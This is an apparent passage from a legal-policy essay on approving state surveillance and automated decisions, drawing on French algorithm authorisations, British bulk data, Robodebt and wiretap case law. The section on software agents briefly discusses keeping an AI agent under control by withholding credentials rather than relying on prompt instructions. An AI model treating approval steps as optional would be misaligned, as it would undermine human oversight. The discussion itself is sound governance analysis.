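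The approver of the courier model would have to decide whether catching couriers justifies scoring 2,300 people, and whether the model needs the number-plate log as well as the call records. She would want to know how many innocent people the model flags, what staff may do with the ranking and when the permission runs out. Tests on old cases might also reveal a fault that no one would notice by reading single files, such as too much weight on night driving.

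But she would know nothing about Marsh. She might reasonably accept a tool whose flags are mostly wrong, provided that analysts check them, and still nobody would have asked why Marsh rang a suspect twice. Her mistakes would also do more harm, since one bad approval affects everyone in the data. And she may find it harder to refuse. When a judge turns down one wiretap, the agency loses one lead, but shutting down a system that hundreds of analysts use every day could disrupt the whole agency.

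### How France approves an algorithm

French law has allowed intelligence services to scan connection data with algorithms since 2015. It requires approval for the scan itself, even though no official reads the data. This requirement is stricter than the American and British rules on sorting data already held. Parliament rewrote the procedure in August 2026 with *Loi n° 2026-791* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2026).

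Suppose France's domestic intelligence service wants to find dock workers who help drug smugglers at Le Havre. It asks the GIC, an office under the prime minister, to build a program to find them. According to a report by the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, the oversight commission (CNCTR) helps design such programs, although no law requires it to. This probably makes the programs better, but it also means that the commission later judges something it helped design.

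The full commission then has 30 days to give the prime minister an opinion, or 45 if the program will use complete web addresses. The deadline used to be 72 hours, but in practice the commission did not meet it. The prime minister decides, and may go against the commission. If he does, or if the commission misses its deadline, the program cannot start until the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, has ruled, even if he claims it is urgent.

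Once he has authorised the program, the GIC obtains connection data from phone and internet companies and runs the program on it. The intelligence services cannot see this data, and the GIC must immediately destroy whatever the program does not flag. Sabine Thillaye, who reported on the bill for the lower house's law committee, said the programs look at things like location, contacts and the types of website domain visited, and do not learn from the data (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 52* (2026)).

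Suppose the program flags a phone. The alert does not name the phone's user. To identify them, the service needs a second authorisation from the prime minister or his delegate, again after an opinion from the commission. The GIC then identifies the user and collects the related data, which the service may use for 60 days, after which the data must be destroyed. If the service wants to tap the phone, it has to make an ordinary application about that person.

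The first authorisation of a program lasts two months, and each renewal lasts four. Each renewal request must include the number of alerts and an analysis of their relevance, so a program whose alerts are mostly irrelevant should be hard to renew. Case-by-case approval rarely produces this kind of feedback. For example, a judge who approves a wiretap usually doesn't learn whether the target was guilty.

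The second authorisation is the most attractive part of the regime because it brings back case approval when a person loses his anonymity. But the approver may give Morel's case less thought than this suggests. The Sénat's report describes the authorisation's main purpose as controlling the number of alerts and preventing uncontrolled access to data if an algorithm malfunctions. The approver also has to decide from anonymous connection data, which may not show that Morel works nights on the docks.

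### How much the French system is used

France has put eight algorithms into service since 2017, two of them in 2025, and six are still running, according to the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), the parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence. Each takes about 18 months to design. The committee found that some had not produced the hoped-for results, but thought it was too early to draw conclusions.

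The committee's public account omits the number of people the services identified through these alerts. That number matters more than the number of algorithms, because six programs could lead to a dozen identifications a year or to thousands. Secrecy does not obviously justify withholding it, since the commission already publishes an estimate of how many people the services monitor by all methods (24,308 in 2024).

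At a hearing in September 2025, Vincent Mazauric, the commission's president, described how it judges a proposed algorithm (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 94* (2025)). It rejects one that is too broad because that would threaten people's freedom. It would also reject one that is too narrow, and he asked whether an algorithm that produced one alert every six months could be necessary. He insisted the technique is not mass surveillance, because it looks for certain signals within a defined group.

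Thillaye's description is harder to reconcile with that, because she told her committee that the GIC requisitions a massive volume of connection data and that the programs analyse all of it. The disagreement is partly about what "mass surveillance" means. The French system avoids it if the term means officials learning what many people do, as long as alerts are few. But the term could also mean the state using machines to examine many people's communications records, which the system does before discarding most of the results.

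The arrangement therefore works only if the algorithms produce few alerts, because a small office handles the resulting requests. Mazauric said the commission had 14 case officers for about 100,000 requests a year, on top of 120 to 130 inspections, and would soon reach its limit. If France ran twenty algorithms and each produced ten alerts a day, the commission would receive 73,000 more requests a year. It would then have to rush its opinions, or the prime minister would have to switch some programs off.

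### What the Constitutional Council struck down

At first the services could use algorithms only against terrorism. In 2021 Parliament let the algorithms analyse complete web addresses, and in 2024 it added national defence and foreign interference as purposes. In 2025 it tried to add organised crime through a law on drug trafficking.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws respect the constitution, struck down that extension on 12 June 2025 because of the web addresses. A phone record shows that Morel connected to a site, but a complete address can show that he read a page about depression. The council held that the law allowed large-scale automated analysis of data that might reveal what people wrote or read, and set no condition on what the addresses disclosed. It also struck down the 2021 permission, which the services had not yet used.

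The government could cite the commission's examination of every algorithm as a safeguard. But according to the council's official commentary, quoted in the Sénat's report, Parliament itself has to limit the data and cannot leave the safeguard entirely to the commission's oversight. That seems right for any system approval, because a vague statute gives an approver little basis for refusing a service that wants more data, and the next approver may allow more.

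The August 2026 law restored both powers with limits. A program may use a complete web address if it leads to material related to the threat, if there are serious reasons to think that people use the page for such a threat, or if its technical features could reveal one. For organised crime, the law covers drug and arms trafficking and related laundering, where the offence carries ten years in prison. All the purposes except terrorism lapse on 1 July 2029 unless Parliament renews them, and the government must report on them by the start of 2029.

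Opponents in the Assemblée nationale raised two objections. The stronger was that "serious reasons" invites a broad reading. A journalist or a worried parent who reads about trafficking at Le Havre visits pages related to the threat. Opponents also argued that the commission only advises and the government alone makes the final decision, but the Conseil d'État has to rule before the prime minister can override the commission. Thillaye acknowledged that the new criteria limit what a program may look for but do not reduce the volume of data the programs analyse. Innocent readers such as the journalist therefore have to be screened out at the second authorisation.

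### British bulk datasets

Britain requires approval for collections of data but leaves most later searches to the agencies. A bulk personal dataset, such as a set of travel records, covers many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services and are unlikely to become so. MI5, MI6 or GCHQ needs a warrant under the double lock to keep and examine one. Once the warrant is in force, an analyst can look up a person without a new warrant, though the search must still be necessary and proportionate.

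In 2024 Parliament extended these warrants from six months to twelve and created a lighter regime for data in which people have a low or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as news archives and online encyclopaedias. The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, authorises each of these datasets, and no minister is involved. A judicial commissioner can approve a whole category in advance, and datasets that fit it then need no separate approval from a commissioner.

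The argument for this change was largely about AI. David Anderson's 2023 review found that the old rules made it harder for the agencies to train machine-learning models, which need large amounts of ordinary data. An agency that trains a model to recognise weapons in photographs is not looking for any of the people in them. Requiring a minister and a judge to approve the use of a dataset such as an encyclopaedia also wastes time they could spend on cases such as Marsh's phone.

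It is hard to decide what else belongs in the category. Marsh may not mind strangers reading one public post about a wardrobe he delivered, but he would probably mind an agency combining it with ten years of other posts to work out where he sleeps. Although each post is public, the agency can learn something from the combination that no reader of a single post would. A commissioner who approves a category called "public posts" has to foresee such uses, because she may not see each dataset and an authorisation can cover examining the data as well as training on it.

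The same act tightened the rules on bulk datasets by requiring an intelligence service to get a double-lock warrant to examine one on another organisation's computers without taking a copy. It also loosened the rules on internet connection records, which the services and the National Crime Agency can now request to find unknown suspects. Previously, they had to know when someone had used a particular service. Now they can describe a pattern, such as devices that connect to banking apps and to a fraudster's control server at the same time. Since there is no suspect yet, whoever approves the request judges the pattern, the period and the services.

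### American rules for AI itself

The French and British rules concern data, but an agency may also need approval to use AI at all. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security systems, the computers that handle intelligence and military work. It banned some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing humans from the decisions critical to a president's choice to use nuclear weapons.

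It put other uses in a high-impact category, including tracking someone in real time by biometrics alone for police or military action, and classifying a person as a suspected terrorist where this could affect their liberty or ability to enter the country. Agencies had to test these systems, assess their risks, train their operators and ensure that humans could oversee them. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

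The framework's standing is uncertain. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for it and told officials to review the policies made under that order. He did not expressly rescind the framework. An agency could still follow it, but its staff have reason to doubt that the White House would object if they stopped.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 also lets chief AI officers waive the safeguards for high-impact AI in civilian systems, on nearly the same grounds. The officer must assess the particular system, record the reason, track the waiver and report it to the budget office within 30 days. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so these rules mostly affect police and immigration work.

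A power to waive safeguards is sensible in some cases. For example, an agency might need to use a translation tool in an earthquake before it has finished testing the tool. But the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants the tool, and is often responsible for getting it to use more AI. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver first. An agency can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that its tool is not a principal basis for any decision, as Homeland Security did with its border towers.

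### Canada's levels of approval

Canada requires more senior approval for systems that could do more harm. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire about the system, the data and the people affected, and the score places the system on one of four levels. As first written, the directive required no special approval for the two lower levels. The third level required approval from the department's most senior official, and the fourth required approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. At the two higher levels, a human also had to make the final decision.

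The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), drafted late that year, would make the responsible official more visible. A senior official would have to approve the impact assessment, whereas the earlier text only required the official to complete and release it. Departments would also have to test for accuracy as well as bias and record every time staff override the system. Those records could help departments detect inadequate review. For example, if officers never override a tool known to be wrong in one case out of ten, they may be accepting its results without checking them.

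The scale concentrates approvers' time where mistakes would do the most harm. Its weakness is that the department scores its own system and may be tempted to describe it in ways that keep it out of the fourth level.

The directive would also do little for someone like Marsh, because it excludes national security systems. It covers systems that make an administrative decision about a "client" or a related assessment, such as a ruling on a benefit claim. Someone whom an intelligence agency ranks as a possible courier is hardly its client, and the ranking is not a formal decision.

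### Conditions set by the supplier

Companies that sell AI to governments can impose their own limits on its use. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over Anthropic's bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write contracts that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop the two bans. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could shut it out of defence work.

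Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a Pentagon designation made under a separate statute. Neither interim ruling settled whether a supplier may hold the military to conditions that are not in the law.

The Pentagon has a serious case. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can replace the people who write the laws, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. They cannot see the classified facts behind an operation, and they could change their terms next year. A commander needs to know that a tool will not refuse a request in the middle of a mission. If every supplier set its own rules, the limits on the state would depend on which company had won the contract.

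Anthropic replied that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can lawfully buy location and browsing data about Americans without a warrant, and AI can combine that scattered data into a detailed account of a person's life. Anthropic also argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons. A company may also decline to sell something, and the Pentagon can buy from another company if it dislikes the terms.

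The Pentagon seems to be right about who should set limits in the long run. A supplier that sets conditions on use is in effect approving the system, but it answers to shareholders, and a company with worse values could use the same position to favour its political friends. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and the law has large gaps where software reads data that the state already holds or has bought. Until legislators fill those gaps, a supplier is one of the few participants in surveillance that a leader can neither dismiss nor order to cooperate. That protection is weak, because the leader can hire a competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

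The terms that OpenAI published allow all lawful purposes. They also state that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same authorities. These terms write existing approval requirements into a commercial contract but create no new ones. If the department changed a policy so that a decision no longer required a human, the wording quoted here would not require one either.

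OpenAI later added that the government would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" leaves room for dispute, because an agent who asks who supplies a broker in Dubai may learn that it is Dana Reyes of Ohio without having set out to watch an American. The company also said it would keep control of its technical safeguards, which may matter more in practice because a contract term is of little use if the supplier cannot see how a classified customer uses the product.

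### Proving that the human check works

All these arrangements let an agency point to a human somewhere in the process. Green's proposal would require evidence that the planned form of human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The agency must also justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Under the proposal, human oversight does not make a tool acceptable when the tool is untrustworthy or violates basic rights. The agency then publishes the justification and may not use the tool until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic body has approved it.

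An agency that wants to rank people should carry this burden because it knows its own data and staff, while Marsh does not know that the ranking exists. The agency can also get the evidence, through a field trial like Dane County's or planted test cases. If the National Crime Agency had tested its analysts this way, the commissioner would at least know how often their review removes an innocent driver from the list.

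Secrecy limits public review. An agency cannot publish everything about how the courier model works, because smugglers could use the details to evade it. France gives its parliamentary intelligence committee a version of the government's report that describes the algorithms. Such an arrangement falls short of public review, but it would let people outside the executive check the test results. The agency could still publish the tool's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how often its flags are wrong.

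Good test results can also become outdated, because analysts may be less careful in routine work than in a trial and the supplier may replace the model every few months. To keep Green's evidence current, an approver would have to require a new test whenever the model, the data or the staff's workload changed substantially.

More seriously, democratic approval cannot protect people whom the majority does not care about. Under Green's procedure, a legislature could see sound evidence that a tool finds undocumented migrants, learn that it also flags many citizens with foreign names, and still approve it. His proposal is therefore a good condition for adopting a tool, but a poor substitute for having someone consider each person it flags. Green does not want governments to leave decisions to algorithms alone, and an agency could follow his procedure while still requiring human approval of each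 serious act.

### What software agents should still have to ask

System approval will become more common as agencies use software agents. An investigator might tell one in the evening to find the smuggling ring's couriers. By morning it could have taken six hundred steps, including translating messages, ranking the 2,300 people, reading Marsh's public posts, drafting a request for his call records and starting to look into his sister. Asking the investigator to approve every step would only cause approval fatigue.

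Case approval should depend on what a step does to a person, however many steps there are.

| What the agent wants to do | Approval that seems appropriate |
|---|---|
| Translate, sort or remove duplicates from records the agency already holds | System approval |
| Rank people under code numbers | System approval, with tested error rates and an expiry date |
| Find out who one of the numbers belongs to | Case approval, which can be quick |
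| Collect everything available about Marsh in one profile | Case approval |
| Get his call records, listen to his calls or enter his phone | Case approval by someone outside the investigation |
| Write to him while posing as a customer | Case approval, as for an undercover officer |
| Start the same work on his sister | A new case approval |
| Put him on a watchlist or send officers to stop him | Case approval, and the officers' own legal grounds |

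The fourth row goes further than most current law. Under the usual rules, an agent that may look at ten sources separately may also combine them, and no single step is intrusive enough to need permission. Someone has to decide when these harmless steps together amount to an investigation of Marsh. A workable rule might require the agent to stop once it starts keeping a file on a particular person. Agencies will object that this catches trivial cases, and they will sometimes be right, so the rule would need an exception for brief checks that rule someone out.

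The approval requirement also has to be enforced by more than an instruction to the agent. If the agent holds the password for the call-records system and a prompt tells it to wait for approval, the requirement is only as reliable as the agent is at following that instruction. It is safer to withhold the password until the approver has agreed, and then to give the agent access to Marsh's records alone, for a fixed time. The French rules already separate the office that runs the algorithm from the service that wants the names, so neither the service nor its software can see the data without making a request.

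## What a signature does for accountability

When Congress passed its wiretap law, Title III, in 1968, it wanted someone to answer for each tap. At first, only the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated, could authorise federal investigators to ask a judge for a wiretap. The Senate committee explained that if abuses occurred, "the lines of responsibility lead to an identifiable person", and it expected this provision alone to do much to prevent abuse. The US Supreme Court quoted this passage in *United States v. Giordano* in 1974.

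Answerability needs more than a name, though. There must be a dated record of what the approver saw and what she agreed to, and she must have given her reasons at the time. A court, inspector or committee must then be able to question her, and someone must face a consequence if her answer is poor. If Peter Marsh had only the approver's name, he would know who let the National Crime Agency listen to his calls, but she would not have to explain why.

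### The wrong official in *Giordano*

In October 1970 a man named Giordano sold drugs to an undercover agent, and a federal prosecutor in Maryland applied to tap his phone. The application stated that Will Wilson, an Assistant Attorney General, had authorised the request, and a judge granted it the same day. But Wilson had not reviewed the request, and someone in his office had signed his name to the authorisation letter. The Attorney General's executive assistant had made the decision while the Attorney General was away from Washington. The assistant knew how his boss had decided earlier cases, concluded that he would approve this one too, and had the Attorney General's initials put on a memorandum.

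The government argued in the appeals court that the assistant was the Attorney General's "alter ego". According to OpenJurist's *United States v. Giordano*, it reasoned that the Attorney General had kept responsibility for the decision, so an identifiable person was still accountable. The argument is reasonable, since he could have answered for his assistant's choices. But the Supreme Court found that Congress had required the judgement of a particular senior official before any request reached a judge. It kept the recordings out of the trial. It also excluded recordings from a later extension, which the Attorney General had approved himself, because that application relied on the first tap.

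The court accepted that the rule would prevent some wiretaps that a judge would very likely have allowed. Professor Blakey, who drafted the bill that Title III was based on, had told a House committee in 1967 that investigators would have to let a case go if there was no time to reach the Attorney General.

The assistant in *Giordano* did roughly what a predictive model would do. A model trained on an Attorney General's past decisions might forecast the next one very accurately and add his initials within a second. The case suggests that American courts would reject such an approval however accurate the forecast, because the law requires the official's own judgement.

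The court was more lenient about errors in the paperwork. In *United States v. Chavez*, decided the same day, the application named an Assistant Attorney General as the approver, although the Attorney General himself had approved the tap. According to Justia's summary, the court held that this mistake did not require excluding the evidence. The ruling is fair to the prosecution, since the right person had made the decision, but it gives officials less reason to record the approver correctly. A wrong name can prevent anyone from finding the person who should answer for the decision.

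### The minister who did not consider the case

In July 1973 a junior minister made an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the president of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. The law allowed such an order if the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland considered that someone was involved in terrorism. The government could hold the person for 28 days, and longer if the police referred the case to a commissioner. Adams tried to escape twice and was convicted of both attempts in 1975.

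In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions because the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had not personally considered the case. The law treated making an order and signing it as separate steps. A junior minister could sign the order, but it was still an order "of the Secretary of State". The court also thought Parliament would have wanted the Secretary of State to make such a momentous decision himself, and it saw no evidence that this would have been an impossible burden.

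Parliament has since tried to reverse the result. The *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023* declared that junior ministers had always been able to make these orders and barred claims and compensation based on the flaw. In February 2024 the High Court in Belfast ruled that these provisions breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The new Labour government did not appeal on this point but promised to find a lawful way to block the payments, as The Irish Times' *New UK legislation moves to block payouts to Gerry Adams* (2025) reported.

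The government's Northern Ireland Troubles Bill, as introduced in October 2025, would again treat junior ministers' orders as the Secretary of State's own, with retrospective effect. A peer asked how this could be compatible with the convention after the High Court's ruling. The government called the clauses an "alternative approach" and referred to an earlier statement (Parallel Parliament, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2026). MPs passed the bill by 330 votes to 178 in October 2026 (The Irish Times, *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict*, 2026), and the House of Lords debated its principles on 2 December (4ni, *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, 2026).

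In the earlier statement, UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), the government's main argument is that ministers at the time believed they were acting lawfully, that nobody has disputed the grounds for detaining Adams, and that the Secretary of State would have made the same decision on the same material. This argument has some merit, because the junior minister was also a politician who answered to Parliament, and many people would find it strange to pay compensation because the wrong minister read a file.

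But the argument that the decision would have been the same could excuse almost any missing approval, and the assistant made the same argument in *Giordano*. Nobody can know what Whitelaw would have asked. The statement also describes the flaw as a missing signature, while the court objected that Whitelaw had not considered the case. If he had signed the orders without reading them, they would have had the same problem.

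### Whether software could decide in a minister's name

*Adams* was an exception to the Carltona rule, which lets officials use most of a minister's powers in her name. The rule comes from a 1943 case about an official who requisitioned a factory from a company called Carltona for the war effort. Barristers at FTB Chambers (2020) quote later judges who explained that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own and that she is responsible for it. The official acts as her alter ego, so she has not strictly delegated anything.

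The rule exists because no minister could personally take the thousands of decisions that statutes assign to her. Judges have tolerated it partly because she must answer to Parliament if she gives an important decision to someone too junior to make it. Parliament can exclude the rule, and did so in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 for interceptions such as the tap on Marsh's phone. The Secretary of State must personally decide to issue an interception warrant. A senior official may sign the warrant if she cannot reasonably do so, but only after she has personally authorised it.

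For powers without such a restriction, someone might argue that a department's software can act in the minister's name just as its staff can. The minister would still be responsible. Automation could even reduce one legal risk. Hogan-Doran notes in *Computer says "no"* that it may make improper motives and bad faith less likely.

The Carltona rule assumes that an official can understand the case, explain the decision and lose his job over it. Software cannot lose a job, and its explanation may not match how it reached the result. A minister also has some idea of what her chosen senior civil servant can do, but she may have no idea how a model behaves on an unusual case. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the law on delegation was supposed to keep discretion with politically accountable people but has become very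 permissive. He concludes that the law would face serious challenges accommodating algorithms.

British governments have generally preferred to legislate. Since 1998 a statute has allowed a computer to make social security decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. In 2017 a tax tribunal ruled that a computer could not impose a penalty that the law reserved for an officer, and Parliament changed the law retrospectively in 2020. Legislating is better than stretching the Carltona rule, because Parliament at least has to say which decisions a computer may take, rather than leaving departments to decide for themselves.

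### Two Australian answers

Several Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as a human's. The head of the social security department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions under his or her control, and each decision then counts as the department head's own. Migration law has a similar rule for the minister.

The tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) had the opposite outcome. Mr Pintarich owed a large amount of tax and interest. An official typed some details into a program that produced a standard letter offering to settle the debt for a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office then demanded more interest, saying it had sent the letter by mistake. Two of the three judges sided with the office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind and then express it, and that the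 official had never decided to waive the interest.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that an agency should not be able to disown an official notice because of what an employee had or had not thought. Kerr's view seems much fairer to people who receive such letters, since they cannot tell whether anyone thought about them. Otherwise, an agency could more easily escape its promises as it automated more of its work.

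A statute that assigns the computer's decision to the department head avoids this problem, because someone is always legally responsible and the affected person has a decision to challenge. But the decision can be made without anyone considering the case, so the department head may have no reasons to give.

*Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025) proposes amending Australian law so that automation is never a reason to find that an act is not a decision. Every provision that lets a computer make decisions would also have to identify the humans who are ultimately responsible. The proposals cover police and national security bodies, which many reforms exempt.

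For surveillance, the law can require a human decision before the state acts against someone and still hold the state responsible for whatever its machines do. Pintarich lost because no human had made the decision, while Giordano and Adams won because the right person had not made the decision in their cases. Suppose a supervisor's software approves a search of Marsh's records while the supervisor is asleep. Marsh should be able to argue that the search was unlawful because nobody approved it, but the agency should not be able to use the same fact to claim that it made no decision and owes him no explanation.

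### What the record and the reasons can prove

Software can make the record better than it was in 1970, when it took a court hearing to establish who had approved the tap. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, points out in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that programmers can design automated systems to leave a good audit trail. In Marsh's case, the system could log when the commissioner opened the application, which records she checked and what the ranking was that day. It should also keep a copy of the model it used, because if the agency has replaced that model by the time anyone complains, running the current one would not show why Marsh came ninth.

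English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, although a statute or basic fairness may require them. In *Doody*, a case about how long life prisoners must serve, the House of Lords held that the home secretary must show "how his mind is working". A commissioner could do that for her own decision by writing that she approved the tap because of the two calls and the six nights near the port, and that she gave the ranking little weight. But she could not explain the ranking itself unless someone had explained it to her.

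Sales describes several causes of this opacity. If the supplier is protecting a trade secret, a court can order it to disclose the code in confidence. If judges cannot read the code, they can hear from an expert. But if the model is so complex that its designers cannot explain the result, a court can only ask whether the approver had good grounds to trust it, such as tests on similar cases.

Reasons also need a date. Sales observes that courts strongly resist justifications officials produce after a decision. Language models will make such justifications easier to produce and more convincing. On the day Marsh complained, an agency could generate a careful account of why it had tapped him. A judge can give the reasons proper weight only if the system stored them at the time of the approval and nobody could edit them later.

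The usual forum is judicial review, which is poorly suited to this work. Courts ordinarily decide these cases without live witnesses, expert evidence or routine disclosure of documents, and rely on the public body to explain the relevant facts candidly. Sales thinks that cases about algorithms may need experts and cross-examination, which would be slow and expensive. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025), an article on automated government in Britain, goes further in its abstract, describing both Parliament and the courts as apparently outmoded for this kind of scrutiny. A single claimant's case would also rarely reveal a bias that shows only across thousands of decisions.

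Approval can make it less likely that anyone faces consequences for a bad decision. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the US Supreme Court protected police officers from a lawsuit over a broad search warrant. The Court gave some weight to a supervisor's and a prosecutor's approval of the application before it went to a judge. American judges are immune from damages for their rulings. Each extra signature can therefore make the officers look more reasonable while nobody who signed owes damages. If a warrant application relied on a faulty model, a court might find that everyone involved had acted reasonably, leaving the person whose home was searched without compensation.

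### How responsibility dissolved in Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. Software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no work and was entitled to benefits. She then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government pursued more than 400,000 people and later agreed to repay over A$700 million.

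A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 still stated that no new law was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejects the finding and has said he relied on his officials.

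Senior officials in the two departments that shared the scheme were in charge throughout, but each could point to an assurance from somebody else. Human Services ran the scheme and could treat its legality as a question for Social Services, which was responsible for the policy and could leave the details to Human Services. In 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

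The forums did not work well either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped the person who had complained but few others. Senators asked for the government's legal advice, and ministers refused to release it.

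In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them. By then some had already left, and the commission could not demote or dismiss them.

An agency could split responsibility for the courier model, as happened with Robodebt. The analyst could say that a commissioner had approved the tap, the commissioner could say that the agency had vouched for the model, and the agency could point to the supplier. Robodebt did not require one named official to confirm in writing, before the scheme began, that she had read the legal advice and believed the scheme was lawful. An official who had to sign such a statement would have found it harder to leave the question of lawfulness to another department.

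### When the approver takes the blame for the machine

A signature can also direct blame at the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for an automated system they could not control. In her cases, the nearest human protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators, although a misleading control panel had contributed to their mistakes.

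A police officer who signs off an AI-drafted report takes responsibility for every sentence in it, including those the software invented. A superintendent with forty applications to read may approve one because of a ranking that she cannot check and did not ask for. If the case goes wrong, an inquiry will find her name on the form and could easily conclude that she should have looked more carefully. The form will not name the people who bought the model and set her workload.

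Oversight rules can also shield the agency, as Green warned, and they can shield its suppliers. Wilson and colleagues describe a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. The proposal could have given companies a reason to put a human in the process, or to claim there was one, even if that person could do nothing useful.

This objection is strong when the approver is a junior officer but weaker when the approver is a senior one. The operators at Three Mile Island could not redesign the control panel during the accident. A home secretary can order an agency to test its courier model or stop using it, and a judicial commissioner can refuse every application that cites a ranking without giving its error rate. If they keep approving such applications, they are partly to blame for the result. The 1968 law was right to give the decision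 to officials who could change how the whole department used wiretaps.

Seniority does not guarantee scrutiny. Successive home secretaries had the power to question MI5 about its handling of data but did not use it. A senior approver may also have so little time for each case that she depends on the file even more than a superintendent would.

The other reply is that a rule can make the organisation share the blame. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, consider accountability the main reason for having a human intervene in an automated decision, but argue that human intervention fails without wider governance. European data protection law already makes the organisation that controls the data responsible for complying and for proving that it complies. On their reading, the organisation must assess the human's role before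 it introduces the system and keep assessing it afterwards. An agency then could not simply blame the superintendent, because it would have to show that she had the time, information and authority to disagree.

Rules can also hold managers accountable. In 2024, Congress required the FBI to evaluate its field office leaders every year on whether their staff followed the Section 702 rules. For the courier model, the official who approved the system could answer for its tests, the analyst for what she left out of Marsh's file, and the commissioner for whether she asked the questions the file should have prompted. The supplier could be liable for faults it had concealed. Each of them needs a specific duty, because a vague rule that everyone is responsible would lead to much the same result as Robodebt.

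### When the target never finds out

Giordano could challenge his wiretap because the government had to tell him before the trial that it would use the recordings. Title III also generally requires notice to the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the tap ends, although a judge can postpone it. Adams received no such notice and learned of the flaw from a legal opinion of July 1974, which became public under a rule that released government papers after 30 years. Daly (2020) recounts in *Escape from Carltona?* that the papers showed there were doubts at the time about whether his detention was lawful.

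In its 2025 statement, the government counted the long delay against Adams and noted that no one had raised the point in an earlier case. This is unsurprising, because the detainees who could have brought such a case had not seen the opinion.

Marsh is in a worse position than either man. British law keeps intercepted calls out of almost all trials, so he would probably never get a hearing like Giordano's. The agency also has no general duty to tell him about the tap. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must inform people of serious errors by public authorities, but only if the error caused them significant harm and telling them is in the public interest. A breach of their human rights is not enough by itself. This duty to inform might cover a tap on the wrong phone, but probably not an approval that was merely unwise.

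Inspectors can partly make up for this because they can open a file without waiting for a complaint. They can also compare files and may notice the same wrong sentence in many of them. But they see only a sample, so they may never reach Marsh's file. In Britain they also work for the same office as the judges who approve warrants, so they may find it easier to criticise an agency's application than a judge's decision to accept it. In the Netherlands, one body approves the use of intrusive powers and another supervises it, which makes such criticism less awkward.

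A tribunal can do more for an individual who suspects surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal can examine secret material, cancel a warrant, order an agency to destroy data and award compensation. If it finds nothing unlawful, it tells the complainant only that it has made no determination in his favour, so Marsh would still not know whether anyone had eavesdropped on him. Campaign groups can challenge general practices, as they did over MI5's data, but that ruling did not single out any individual.

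Secrecy can also limit what any forum discloses. In May 2026 the UK Supreme Court, ruling on investigations into killings during the Northern Ireland conflict, accepted that the state must be able to restrict disclosures that would risk national security. But it also held that the Secretary of State has no "unrestrained power to 'veto'" disclosure and that people can challenge a refusal in court, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). The ruling helps bereaved families who know that an investigation exists, but does little for someone who does not know there is anything to disclose.

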